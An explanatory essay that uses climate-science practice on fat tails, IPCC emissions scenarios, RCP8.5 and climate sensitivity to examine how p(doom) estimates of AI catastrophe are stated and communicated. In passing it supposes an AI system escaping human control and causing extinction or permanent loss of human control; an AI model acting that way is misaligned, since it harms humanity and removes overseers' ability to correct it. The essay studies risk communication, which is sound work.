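# Lessons from climate science for communicating the probability of AI catastrophe

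## What makes a catastrophe estimate fat-tailed

A catastrophe estimate gives the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a defined disaster will happen by a stated date. Climate researchers have worked for decades on such estimates for outcomes including extreme warming, ice sheet collapse and the shutdown of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that carries heat north. These outcomes would do enormous damage, their probability is low or poorly known, and nobody has observed one. People who warn that artificial intelligence could kill much or all of humanity face much the same difficulty and have had far less practice with it.

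Most of the practice on the climate side comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that judges how reliable published climate research is but does no research of its own. Its rules require its reports to be neutral on policy, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable. The panel works in cycles, which have recently taken between five and eight years. In each cycle, three working groups cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, and a synthesis report then combines their findings. The fourth assessment report (AR4) came out in 2007, AR5 in 2013 and 2014, and AR6 between 2021 and 2023. Work on AR7 began in July 2023, with the synthesis due in 2029, but governments still cannot agree when the working groups should publish. In early December 2026 they settled the panel's budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again, according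 to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

The best-known estimate of AI catastrophe is p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI researchers and executives had traded such figures for years before a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, brought them to a mass audience. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that figure alongside 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports a wider range. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely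 than a nuclear holocaust.

These people are not all estimating the probability of the same event. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* (2026) defines P(doom) narrowly, as the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, some people also count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out deliberate misuse. A figure's meaning can also change when others repeat it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, presents the same 25% as a chance of human extinction.

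### Thin and fat tails

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity. Its curve usually has a hump over the likely values and a tail on each side over the unlikely ones. For disasters, the main concern is how fast the upper tail falls.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, which means that the probability of an outcome quickly becomes negligible as the outcome gets more extreme. The chance of exceeding the average by five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is about 3 in 10 million. At ten standard deviations, the chance is about 8 in a trillion trillion.

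Under a power law, the chance of an event larger than x is P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest size the law covers and a is the exponent. With an exponent of 2, doubling x only divides the chance by four, however large x already is. For example, if one accident in a hundred kills more than 1,000 people, one in four hundred kills more than 2,000, and one in ten thousand kills more than 10,000.

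A tail is fat when probability falls so slowly with size that extreme outcomes can dominate the average. With an exponent of 2, outcomes more than ten times the minimum make up 1% of cases and contribute 10% of the average. With an exponent of 1.1, they make up 8% of cases and contribute almost 80% of the average. At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite unless outcomes have a maximum size.

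The economist Martin Weitzman did more than anyone to bring the idea of fat tails into the economics of climate change. He calls a tail thin if probability declines exponentially or faster, and fat if it declines polynomially (as a power law does) or slower. Weitzman (2011) notes in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* that "heavy" and "thick" mean the same as "fat". Some distributions, such as the lognormal, fall between his two classes, and writers differ over what to call them.

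Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied the contrast to climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. He fitted a normal curve and a Pareto curve (a power law, here with an exponent of about 3) to the same two points: a 50% chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C. He then compared the probabilities the two curves give for higher sensitivities.

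| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail (Pareto) | Thin tail (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

The two curves agree exactly at 3°C and 4.5°C but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. (Weitzman's article gives 0.3% for the normal curve at 8°C, which looks like a misprint, since his own calibration gives 0.03%.) Weitzman chose his 15% with AR4 in mind, and the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, so the percentages are dated. But the comparison still shows that two analysts can agree about the middle of a distribution and disagree greatly about its end because they chose different formulas for the tail. Weitzman described his curve-fitting as little more than conjecture, and said his purpose was to show how much can depend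 on a seemingly casual choice.

### Why a single event has no tail

A fat tail is a property of a whole probability distribution, so it requires a quantity that varies in size, such as degrees of warming, metres of sea level rise or number of deaths. A p(doom) is a single probability. Somebody who puts human extinction by 2036 at 10% has assigned 10% to extinction and 90% to its absence, with no range of more extreme outcomes over which the probability could tail off. Calling that 10% "fat-tailed" is a category mistake, though an understandable one, since people sometimes use the phrase loosely for any terrible outcome that is likelier than they would wish.

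A fat tail does not guarantee a high probability for any particular disaster. Weitzman also estimated the eventual warming if greenhouse gases stabilized at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, two and a half times the preindustrial level. The thin-tailed curve gives a higher probability than the fat-tailed one for warming of at least 5°C (29% versus 25%), but a much lower probability for at least 10°C (0.1% versus 3.2%). Someone who saw only the 5°C figures could not tell which curve had the fat tail and would probably pick the wrong one.

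Estimates of p(doom) range from well under 1% to 99.99%, but this spread cannot be fat-tailed, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Someone who finds 1% and 30% equally credible has a probability of 15.5% for the purpose of any one decision. Being unsure of the probability may be a good reason to trust it less, but extinction still has no range of sizes that could form a fat tail.

### A curve for AI harms of every size

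A distribution over AI harms would bring the two ideas together. For each number of deaths, one would ask how likely AI is to cause at least that many by a given date, and plot the answers. The curve would start high, with accidents that kill a handful of people, and end at the population of the world. A p(doom) that means extinction is simply the height of this curve at its far end. (A p(doom) that means loss of control has no fixed place on it, because people could lose control of society and stay alive.)

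Forecasters have estimated the probability of AI harm at some levels of severity, but nobody has estimated it across the full range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050.

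Taken at face value, the experts' two answers describe an extremely fat tail. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 50 doubled 24 times. Over those 24 doublings, the probability falls only from 62% to 2%, or by about 13% per doubling, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.2. With an exponent of 2, it would have fallen to about 2 in a thousand trillion. With an exponent of 0.2, the average number of deaths is finite only because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive.

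The two figures should not be taken quite at face value. Damage alone can satisfy the lower threshold, the figures are medians from separate questions, and two points are not enough to determine a curve. The same answers would also be consistent with ordinary AI accidents having a thin tail while a separate mechanism, such as a system escaping human control, leads directly to the most severe outcomes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses as well as global ones, because people can observe smaller losses, and these may hold information about the larger risks. He is right to offer this only as a possibility, since it depends on small and large harms having common causes. If extinction would come about through a separate mechanism, a long record of minor accidents might provide very little information about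 its probability.

The nearest thing to a full distribution comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks over the next five years, the experts divided their probability among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top grade began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. The experts gave that grade a 21.5% probability for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming no new safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an expert figure of 0.3% by 2030 for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Much of the gap could come from the difference in thresholds, since the institute's is some 800 times higher in deaths and no amount of financial damage can meet it.

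Even this survey cannot show whether the tail is fat. Its top grade has no upper limit, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same grade, and the results don't show how probability is distributed beyond a million deaths. The summary score loses still more information. MIT FutureTech's chart *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the grades from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by probability. In its worked example, a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe scores 2.55, and the catastrophe contributes only 0.25 of that. Because the scale gives catastrophic harm only five times the weight of negligible harm, it makes any tail look thin.

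### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability can mean either an observed frequency or a degree of belief. When an insurer puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 500 a year, the figure is a frequency that comes from counting fires across a large number of similar cases. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows, and it doesn't require a record of past cases. Someone with a 10% belief is committed to accepting certain bets and refusing others, and should revise the belief when evidence arrives.

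The probability of an unprecedented event can only be a degree of belief. Humanity has never gone extinct, but we cannot tell from that whether the risk is negligible or is substantial and new. One can look for a frequency in a wider class of events, such as the extinction of other species, but *What is "p(doom)"?* recommends treating such base rates sceptically. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the proposed classes, including animal extinctions and past upheavals like the industrial revolution, as too unlike extinction by AI. Saeri and colleagues note that their own percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

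Critics of p(doom) often object that no data back the figures. Shendruk (2026) argues this in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and Hinton, who has a figure of his own, told CNN that people who give such numbers are reporting a "gut feeling". The objection is correct if it means that the figures are not based on observed frequencies, but that does not fully separate AI from climate. There is one Earth, and its climate sensitivity is a single unknown number, so a probability curve for it describes the state of scientists' knowledge rather than how often each value occurs. Observations constrain the middle of that curve well, but as Weitzman stresses, they are scarce far out in the tail, where the analyst has to rely on largely subjective prior beliefs.

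Climate researchers can rule out many beliefs about warming using the physics of heat and radiation, thermometer records, and ice cores that preserve air from the past 800,000 years. Far less evidence of this kind constrains beliefs about extinction by AI, so informed people's estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of a hundred without anyone having made an obvious mistake.

A climate figure for the far tail and a p(doom) are therefore the same kind of probability, with very different support, and producing either involves roughly the same sequence of steps. Estimators first state the event, the deadline and the assumptions. They then use physical evidence to learn what they can about the tail, and calculate the expected loss, which Weitzman's dismal theorem shows is difficult when the tail is fat. If the models give no answer, they can ask experts, and must then decide whether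 the evidence supports a number at all. They also have to choose words or figures to express a number, and find a way to report an outcome whose probability is unknown. The last steps are choosing who assesses and issues the estimate, and presenting it to the public. Climate researchers have tried something at every step, with mixed results, and judging which practices suit AI requires looking at all of the steps.

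## Stating the event, the deadline and the assumptions

A probability is meaningful only when the estimator has specified the event, the deadline and the assumptions. A different choice for any of these can greatly alter the figure, even if the estimator's view of the danger stays the same. If Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade were exactly 10%, and the risk were the same every year, the same belief would imply a chance of about 4% over four years and about 54% by 2100.

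The assumptions matter as much as the date. The two sentences of Hubinger's post that Shendruk quotes contain no condition about policy, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the figure as the chance "without proper safeguards". If the risk were 10% without safeguards, and there were an even chance of safeguards that removed it completely, the overall risk would be 5%. Someone who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether Hubinger meant the risk without safeguards or the overall risk.

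### How the IPCC handles assumptions

Future warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much people emit. The IPCC gives probabilities for the climate's response, but it projects warming separately for each of several scenarios, which assume different emissions paths. In AR6, the "very likely" range (the panel's term for a probability of at least 90%) for warming by 2081–2100 was 1.0–1.8°C under very low emissions, 2.1–3.5°C under intermediate emissions and 3.3–5.7°C under very high emissions.

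These are conditional probabilities, meaning that each holds only if its scenario does. To get an overall probability, one multiplies each conditional probability by the probability of its scenario and adds up the results:

P(event) = P(event | A) × P(A) + P(event | B) × P(B) + …

Here A, B and so on are scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping. The IPCC provides the first factor in each term but not the second. In slides for a side event at the UN climate talks, the IPCC (2023) said that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined", and that scientific uncertainty is distinct from uncertainty about scenarios.

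Some researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, so "cannot be defined" is too strong. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give a better reason for leaving probabilities out in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the emissions scenarios for AR7. Studies that estimate these probabilities need methodological choices and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share.

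Leaving out the probability of each emissions scenario helps the IPCC stay neutral on policy, as it is required to do. Governments are its main audience and have a great deal of influence over emissions, so a probability for high emissions would partly be a forecast of what they will do. Leaving it out also keeps the climate projections separate from political forecasts, so readers can accept that intermediate emissions would very likely bring 2.1–3.5°C of warming whether they expect strict climate policy or none.

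The separation also lets researchers revise one part without changing the other. The scenario developers released the final emissions data for AR7 in September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) then ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so any difference in warming came from the emissions.

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers supply their own. A city planning a sea wall needs to know how likely high sea levels are, and a list of unweighted projections does not provide that. People then pick one scenario and treat it as the forecast, often without noticing. Much of the research literature made this mistake with the RCP8.5 scenario.

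### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a path of very high emissions that modellers published in 2011. The number refers to the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain how it came about. Global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, and clean energy was still expensive. Energy modellers had produced many "baseline" scenarios, which assume no additional climate policy, and the developers chose RCP8.5 to represent the high end of these, at around the 90th percentile. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Other baselines were just as plausible, and some had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a much milder path. (The 90th percentile here is a rank among published scenarios. It does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of emitting more.)

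RCP8.5 assumed no new climate policy, and many users took it for what would happen without such policy. Hausfather and colleagues blame this misreading partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that both scientific and popular writing widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which presented an assumption as a forecast. The label also distorted comparisons. Comparing RCP8.5 with a low-emissions scenario seemed to show the benefit of climate policy, when it actually showed the difference between low emissions and something near the worst case.

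Critics of RCP8.5 first questioned its assumptions about coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario, in which coal even replaces oil as a fuel for vehicles. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) then asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

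Several climate scientists objected. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Michael Mann (2020) pointed out that the comment resembled an earlier piece by Hausfather for the Breakthrough Institute, and that the institute's founder had relied on that piece in a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. This is a reason to worry about how people will use a correction, but it does not make RCP8.5 any more likely. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but thought that doing so was "not very substantive". This underrates the label's effect, because the scenario had no official probability and many readers inferred one from the label.

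*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm et al., 2020) offered a better defence. It found that total emissions under RCP8.5 matched the historical record to within 1%. As TABLE explains, the paper also compared the four pathways with one projection based on policies already in place and another that added announced intentions. RCP8.5 was the best match to both up to mid-century. This is a decent argument for using RCP8.5 to study risks up to 2050. It is a much weaker argument for using it to study the end of the century, because scenarios can have similar totals for decades and then separate widely. The paper also called the scenario's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible", a judgement that has held up poorly. According to Hausfather, the new scenario that freezes policies at 2025 levels has emissions of 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100. SSP5-8.5, the version of RCP8.5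 that AR6 used, has about 126 billion.

AR6 used SSP5-8.5 heavily, but its first working group wrote that the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios "is considered low". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes climate regulation, quoted those words in *IPCC Report Relies on RCP 8.5* and accused the panel of relying on a scenario it did not believe in. The third working group added that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely since AR5 but could not be ruled out. So the IPCC did eventually judge the likelihood of these scenarios in words, but only after many readers had made their own judgment.

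In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues retired the scenario. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In their new "High" scenario, governments roll back current policies and emissions are as high as the team considers plausible in that case. Hausfather calculates that this scenario would produce 3.3°C of warming in 2100 (range 2.6–4.4°C), compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues also dropped baselines with no climate policy at all. Their "Medium" scenario, which extends current policies, reaches 2.9°C, and they warn readers not to treat it as the most likely outcome. Many readers will probably do so anyway, because it is the new scenario closest to "business as usual".

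The retirement led to more misunderstanding. President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong, as though the scenario had been a prediction. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology account for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the Medium scenario. The rest is there because RCP8.5 was never a likely path. Their split assumes that the world would have followed the average baseline without those changes in policy and technology, which they admit nobody can know.

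Extreme warming is still a danger without the worst-case scenario. Hausfather and colleagues estimate about a 2% chance of at least 4°C of warming by 2100 even under Medium emissions, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), van Vuuren said the world was in "a much worse situation" than 15 years earlier because the best-case scenario was gone too.

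The new scenarios still have no probabilities, but they do rely on judgments about probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and call plausibility a subjective judgment. They expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle. They also disclose that every scenario leaves out the effects of climate change on society, an omission that matters most when warming is greatest. Most readers would probably not guess this assumption, and disclosing it allows them to disagree with it.

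### What "doom" leaves open

Many p(doom) figures lack even this much. Shendruk reproduces a typical list, which gives no deadline or assumptions. The figures run from above 0% for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to above 95% for the author Eliezer Yudkowsky, and because Altman's has no upper limit, it is compatible with all the others.

The event is often vague even when the speaker is trying to be careful. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that become smarter than people, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Revkin (2026) reprints the statement in *Are We Cooked?*. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are similarly bad. The usual candidate is permanent loss of human control, but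 people could live well or terribly after losing control. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and a loss of control that people survive a 20% chance can honestly report a p(doom) of 5% or 25%.

Benthall also asks what it means for AI to be the cause. If someone uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everybody, the direct hazard is the virus. If people would have built the virus a few years later without AI, AI mostly made the catastrophe happen sooner. An estimate of the probability of "AI catastrophe" needs a rule for whether to count such cases, and p(doom) figures rarely come with one.

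Deadlines vary just as much. In the same week that Hubinger gave his figure for the next decade, Marks wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years", and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years, according to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026).

People leave assumptions about policy unstated more often than any others. The survey by Saeri and colleagues explicitly asked experts to assume no new safeguards. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) reports that 18 of the survey's 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 under "business-as-usual conditions". Readers could mistake that assumption for a prediction, as many did when RCP8.5 was called "business as usual".

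### Conditional forecasts for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes much closer to the climate practice. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people picked for their record of accurate forecasts). For Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it defined the event as a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave probabilities for three deadlines under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

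| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the increase is more than twelvefold, but from a much lower starting point.

An overall probability requires a weight for each scenario. For illustration, suppose that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. With a 25% chance of rapid progress, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With a 50% chance, it is 6%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the total.

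The two forecasters agree completely about how dangerous AI is and disagree about how fast it will advance, but somebody who hears only "4%" and "6%" would think they disagree about the danger. A single figure also leaves out what might reduce the risk. Another forecaster could reach 4% by giving 4% to both scenarios, in which case the speed of progress would not affect the risk. A forecaster who gives 2% and 10% has at least some reason to want slower progress.

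Without any assumption about progress, the same experts gave the figures already mentioned, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The table does not show how likely they thought rapid progress was, but comparing it with these figures gives an estimate. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios, each figure would imply about a one in four chance of rapid progress. The estimate is crude because progress could fall between the two scenarios, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent in the way one person's probabilities should be.

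The panel's earlier attempt to measure that weight directly shows how easily another figure can be mistaken for a scenario's probability. A 2025 survey seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A forecaster who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects most of the panel to choose something else. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report after critics pointed out the difference, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. Bouchard (2025) also objected that respondents had to choose among three scenarios, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

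### Where scenario-by-scenario reporting misleads for AI

Conditional forecasts are a clear improvement on a bare p(doom), but the IPCC's practice of giving only conditional forecasts does not transfer well to AI. Its main justification is that the scenarios cover human choices and the projections cover physics. The Wave 9 scenarios do not separate human choices from the rest of the forecast in this way. In their written explanations, forecasters said that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Both the choice of scenario and the 10% therefore involve predictions about politics, and two experts could give that same figure while expecting governments to behave very differently.

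For the same reason, the difference between 2% and 10% does not measure what slowing down would achieve. Rapid progress may coincide with other conditions, such as fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and some of the extra risk may come from those. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Climate models have this problem much less, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect whatever the reason for emitting it.

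The speed of AI progress is also much harder to measure than emissions, which researchers can count in tonnes every year. Experts disagree about how fast AI is advancing now, let alone how fast it will advance by 2030, and their views are changing quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. Readers therefore have very little basis for choosing between the 2% and the 10%, and experience with RCP8.5 suggests that many will take the more alarming number.

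Finally, some of the people estimating the risk work at AI companies, which help to set the speed of AI progress. Climate scientists, by contrast, have almost no control over global emissions, so they can treat an emissions path as somebody else's decision. The Pacing the Frontier letter, which Revkin reproduces with a count of 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It also says competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so no single company chooses the speed freely. But each company knows its own research plans far better than the public does. A company that announced a 10% risk "if progress is rapid" without saying how likely rapid progress was would leave out the part of the estimate it was best placed to provide. Along with the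 conditional figures, it should publish how likely it thinks each scenario is and how much its own plans would help to bring that scenario about.

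## Estimating the tail from physical evidence

Once the event and the assumptions are stated, an estimator can look for evidence about the tail. Climate sensitivity is the best example. Researchers know why its upper tail is long, and they have shortened it somewhat over decades of work.

### How feedbacks produce a fat tail

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, in ways that are harder to predict. Suppose that for every degree of warming, these feedbacks add a further fraction f of a degree. The extra warming causes feedbacks of its own, so the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …). If f is below 1, this adds up to

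warming = T0 / (1 − f)

where T0 is the 1.2°C.

With f at 0.65, the formula gives 3.4°C. If the true value is 0.55, the warming is 2.7°C, or 0.8°C less. If it is 0.75, the warming is 4.8°C, or 1.4°C more. Equal errors in f therefore produce unequal errors in warming, and the imbalance grows as the errors get larger. An f of 0.85 gives 8°C and 0.95 gives 24°C, though the formula is too simple to trust at that last value.

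In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used this to explain the long tail in published estimates. They gave f a normal distribution with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. In *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and Armour (2011) calculate that the resulting curve for climate sensitivity has a median of 3.4°C and a 90% range of 2.1–8.6°C. Although the distribution for f is thin-tailed, the resulting one for warming is extremely fat-tailed. Warming exceeds a very high value x only if f is within 1.2/x of 1, so doubling x roughly halves the chance. The far tail is therefore a power law with an exponent of 1, which makes the average infinite.

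Estimates from the temperature record also have a long tail because they, too, divide by an uncertain number that might be close to zero. They divide the observed warming by the net heating that caused it, which is uncertain because air pollution particles have offset an unknown part of the greenhouse effect. If the particles have offset most of it, a small amount of net heating has caused all the warming so far, and the climate must be very sensitive. Roe and Armour's 90% range from this method is 1.5–12.1°C.

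### Whether research can thin the tail

Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding the feedbacks would not narrow the range much. They pointed to the probability of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range at the time. Their formula gives the following results with the average of f held at 0.65.

| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
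|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.003% |

Halving the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10 barely changes the middle column, because about as much probability moves into the band from above as moves out of it below. But the chance of more than 8°C falls by four fifths, and a second halving almost eliminates it.

In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) called the discouraging conclusion a mathematical artefact. The chance of landing in a fixed band is not a measure of spread, and by standard measures the spread in warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the spread in f. They also criticised the normal distribution because it gives some probability to values of f above 1. The formula produces negative warming for those values, so Roe and Baker had in effect cut the curve off at 1. Roe and Armour replied that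 f is the sum of many separate feedbacks, and that such sums tend towards a normal distribution. They also found that no realistic change to the shape of the curve would make the uncertainty in warming symmetrical.

Hannart and colleagues were right about the spread. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the chance of exceeding 8°C also matters more than the chance of landing just above the IPCC's range, and Roe and Baker themselves noted that the chance of exceeding 8°C falls steadily as knowledge of f improves. The choice of a normal distribution is harder to settle. It may describe f well around 0.65, but the probabilities beyond about 10°C depend on how fast the curve falls between f = 0.88 and f = 1, and we can learn little about that from evidence about the middle of the curve.

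Roe and Armour thought that further progress on the tail would probably require combining several estimates, or comparing models with observations in more detail than global averages allow. They also argued that the tail's exact shape is less of a worry because very high warming would take the longest to develop, possibly thousands of years. A sensitivity of 8°C would therefore not mean 8°C of warming by 2100.

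### Combining three lines of evidence

The published range for climate sensitivity hardly moved for decades. The US National Research Council's 1979 Charney report proposed 1.5–4.5°C without attaching a probability. AR4 gave a "likely" range (a probability of at least 66%) of 2–4.5°C. AR5 returned to 1.5–4.5°C, now as a "likely" range, and put the chance of more than 6°C below 10%. Roe and Baker had correctly predicted that the report after AR4 would change little.

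Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) made the breakthrough in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, using studies of individual feedback processes, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. For each line of evidence, they worked out what would have to be true for sensitivity to be very high or very low. A sensitivity of 6°C, for example, is hard to reconcile with the last ice age. It would require the planet to have been 7°C colder than before industrialisation, which is at the extreme end of estimates, and the ice sheets to have affected the energy balance less than half as much as most studies find.

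They then combined the lines using Bayes' rule. This means starting with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and multiplying the prior probability of each possible sensitivity by how probable each line of evidence would be if that value were true. Suppose the ice-age evidence is four times as probable at 3°C as at 6°C, and the historical evidence is twice as probable at 3°C. If their errors are unrelated, together they favour 3°C by eight to one. If the same mistake affects both, they might favour it by little more than four to one.

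The main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C. Sherwood and colleagues repeated it with different assumptions, which affected the 90% range as follows.

| Calculation | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Fatter tails for many inputs | 2.2–4.9°C |
| Without the historical record | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without process studies | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.2–6.4°C |
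| Prior that treats all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable | 2.4–5.7°C |

Fatter tails for the inputs raise the upper end by only 0.2°C. Weitzman's fat and thin curves diverged so much because he constrained them at only two points near the middle, whereas here several lines of evidence count against high values. The comparison stops at the 95th percentile, however, and the choice between fat and thin tails would matter more beyond that. Evidence from ancient climates lowers the upper end the most. The tail also depends heavily on the prior, and therefore on judgement.

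The hardest question was whether the lines of evidence are independent. Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to interpret all three, although for different purposes. Some possible errors would offset each other. A mistake about how strongly particles cool the planet would push the historical estimate one way, while a related mistake about dust would push the ice-age estimate the other way. Errors that push several lines in the same direction are more worrying. The team found one serious candidate, the geographical pattern of recent warming, which models do not fully reproduce. If the pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the process studies and the historical record both overstate sensitivity. Allowing for this shared error widened the 90% range from those two lines from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The change was modest because most of the uncertainty in each line was not shared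 with the other.

### AR6 and the models that ran too hot

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a "likely" range of 2.5–4°C and a "very likely" range of 2–5°C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, compared with 11% under Weitzman's fat-tailed curve and 8% under his thin-tailed one. Evidence had lowered this probability by more than switching from his fat-tailed formula to his thin-tailed one would. However, AR6 gave no combined probabilities for higher values, where the choice of formula matters most.

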